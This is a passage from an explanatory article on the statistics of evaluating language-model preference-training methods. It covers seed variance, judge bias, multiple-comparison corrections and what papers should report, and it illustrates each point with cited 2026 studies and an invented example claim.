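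Related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Judging each pair of answers in both orders produces 1,610 verdicts from 805 prompts, but the sample size is still 805. The first version of Arena-Hard drew two prompts from each of 250 topics, so a careful analysis would treat each topic as one cluster. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that correctly accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error.

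When a benchmark has no more prompts, each model can answer the same prompts several times. Averaging the results reduces the noise from random variation between answers, but not the noise from which prompts the benchmark contains. Wang found that the variation between answers was usually the larger source of noise, so repeating the prompts often helps.

Using the same random numbers to sample from both models can also reduce noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples this way on tests with right and wrong answers. The models must have the same vocabulary, as two models trained from the same SFT model normally do.

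### How many training runs

The error bars so far don't account for randomness in training. If the team retrained either model with a different seed, the model's score would change even on the same prompts, and the size of that change varies widely between experiments.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds, for ordinary DPO and for a new variant that scored about 4 points higher. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two SimPO runs both scored 57.2%, while two runs of KTO, another preference method, scored 47.8% and 50.3%. The KTO runs differed more on one group of 200 questions, where they scored 35.0% and 41.5%.

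The choice of random seed for training can also reverse a result. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), researchers trained a model on its own majority answers with three different seeds and tested it on the same 175 problems each time. With the first seed, the model solved 20 problems it had failed before training and failed 11 it had solved. With the second, it gained 19 and lost 29, and with the third, it gained 18 and lost 24.

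Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, ran SFT three times to train a model to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They calculated that, at that noise level, detecting a 6.3-point difference with 90% probability would take about 11 runs per method, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points.

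Miller's planning formula separates the noise from prompts and the noise from answers. Adding a term for training gives

variance of the gain = (a + b / (rk)) / n + 2t² / r

Here a is the variance from lasting differences between the models on particular prompts, and b is the variance from luck in the answers and verdicts. Each method has r training runs, each run answers every prompt k times, and t is the standard deviation between training runs. For the invented claim, suppose a is 0.1, b is 0.2 and t is 2 points. The team could then spend four times as many judgments in three ways:

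| Design | Judgments | Standard error, in points | 4-point gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1,610 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Four answers to each prompt | 6,440 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Four times as many prompts | 6,440 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Four training runs of each method | 6,440 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The extra judgments hardly help unless they are used to evaluate new training runs. If t were 0.4 points, one run of each method would give a standard error of 2.0 points, and adding prompts would help more than adding runs. A team therefore needs at least a rough estimate of t to plan well, but a company choosing between two finished models can ignore it.

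With only a few runs, the 95% interval must also extend further than the usual 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared a new reinforcement learning method with an existing one, using the same three seeds for both. The gains were 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points. Each pair of runs counts as one observation, and with three observations the multiplier is 4.3, so the interval runs from 1.6 to 4.7 points. It accounts for random variation between training runs on the study's 14 benchmarks, but not for the choice of questions, because every run answered the same ones.

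### If the team tried six settings

Now suppose the team tried six configurations of its method, reported the best, and ran DPO only once. If all six were exactly as good as DPO, and any two runs got different verdicts on 30% of the prompts, the best of the six would still lead DPO by 1.7 points on average. The chance of a lead of 4 points or more would be about 8%, compared with 2% for a single configuration, so a 4-point lead that looked fairly convincing would now be weak evidence.

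Testing the chosen configuration on fresh prompts would remove this luck, but the team also has to try six configurations of DPO to make the search equal.

### If the opponent changes

Repeating the comparison against a second opponent tests whether the gain depends on how one candidate happens to match up with the first opponent. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the gain in percentage points will change, but the gap in log-odds will stay near 0.18. Against an opponent as strong as the DPO model, the DPO model should win about 50% of the time and the other candidate about 55%. Against an opponent that the DPO model beats 80% of the time, the other candidate should win about 83%.

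Each gap has a standard error of about 0.09 in log-odds. If the errors are independent, a second gap anywhere from −0.06 to 0.43 would be compatible with the first, so a gain of zero against the new opponent would not be very surprising.

When Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a larger open model as the rater of training answers, their Llama model kept 62% of its gain with GPT-4o as the opponent, but 45% with GPT-4-0613. They ran each version once, so it is hard to tell whether the opponent or chance caused the difference.

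### If another judge reads the answers

A second judge helps detect favoritism, which is a particular risk when the first judge also helped make the training data. GPT-4o did both in Tsai and colleagues' main experiments. They cite a study in which a measure of this favoritism averaged about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the answers, and 3–9% when the two models came from the same family.

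Suppose a judge from another developer gives the new model 33% and the DPO model 32%. The gain has dropped from 4 points to 1, perhaps because the first judge was biased toward the new model's style. But this drop has its own standard error, which the team can calculate from the differences between the two judges' results on each prompt. If that error is 2 points, the 3-point drop is suggestive at most.

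Two judges may also share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, so their agreement is only limited reassurance. Human judgments are a better check, but a win rate estimated from 200 decisive judgments has a standard error of 3.5 points. A sample of that size could expose a large bias but could not confirm a win rate of 55%.

A null test checks the whole evaluation procedure by comparing things known to be equal. For its null test, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples of answers from the same model. About 5% of such comparisons should come out significant at the 5% level, and a higher share means the error bars are too small. The paper cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. If the team's paired standard error were 40% too small, its 4-point gain would be only 1.2 standard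 errors. Comparing two DPO models trained with different seeds would extend the test to random variation in training.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Papers usually compare a new method with several existing ones, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time. The rate would be 26% if the tests were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in three of them.

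The Bonferroni correction, which here divides the threshold by six, lowered the rate to 4.2%. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after it. One of those three was not significant under another reasonable analysis, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033.

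The invented claim has a p-value of about 0.04 in the paired test. If the team also compared its method with five methods besides DPO, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0083, and the gain over DPO would no longer count as significant unless the team had named DPO in advance as its main comparison. The correction must cover every comparison the team made, including those it left out of the paper. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, tests all pairs and adjusts their p-values together.

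### What a paper should report

Fuller reporting lets readers find problems that average scores alone would hide. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang and colleagues print standard errors beside their AlpacaEval win rates. Most match what the win rates imply for 805 prompts, but two of the Llama 3 figures do not. MixDPO's win rate of 36.7% has a standard error of 0.92 points, but the expected value is 1.70. SelectiveDPO's 30.4% has a standard error of 1.76 points, which is impossible for 805 scores between 0 and 1 with that average. Some of these numbers are probably copying errors.

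*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that researchers should go further and publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. For preference methods, a useful report would contain:

| What to report | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Scores before and after training, with the prompts, opponent and judge | Whether a ceiling, a floor or a badly matched opponent distorts the gain |
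| Direct wins, losses and ties against the comparison method | Whether the gain depends on an outside opponent |
| The paired standard error and the share of prompts with different verdicts | Whether the test was large enough to detect the gain |
| The score of every training run | Whether the gain is larger than the luck of training |
| Every configuration tried for each method, and the prompts used to choose among them | Whether one method got a longer search or a lucky pick |
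| Results from a second judge or a human sample | Whether the gain depends on one judge's taste |
| Every comparison made, with corrected p-values | Whether the paper shows only its best results |
| Each prompt, both answers and the verdict | Wrong verdicts, differences in length, and errors in any of the entries above |
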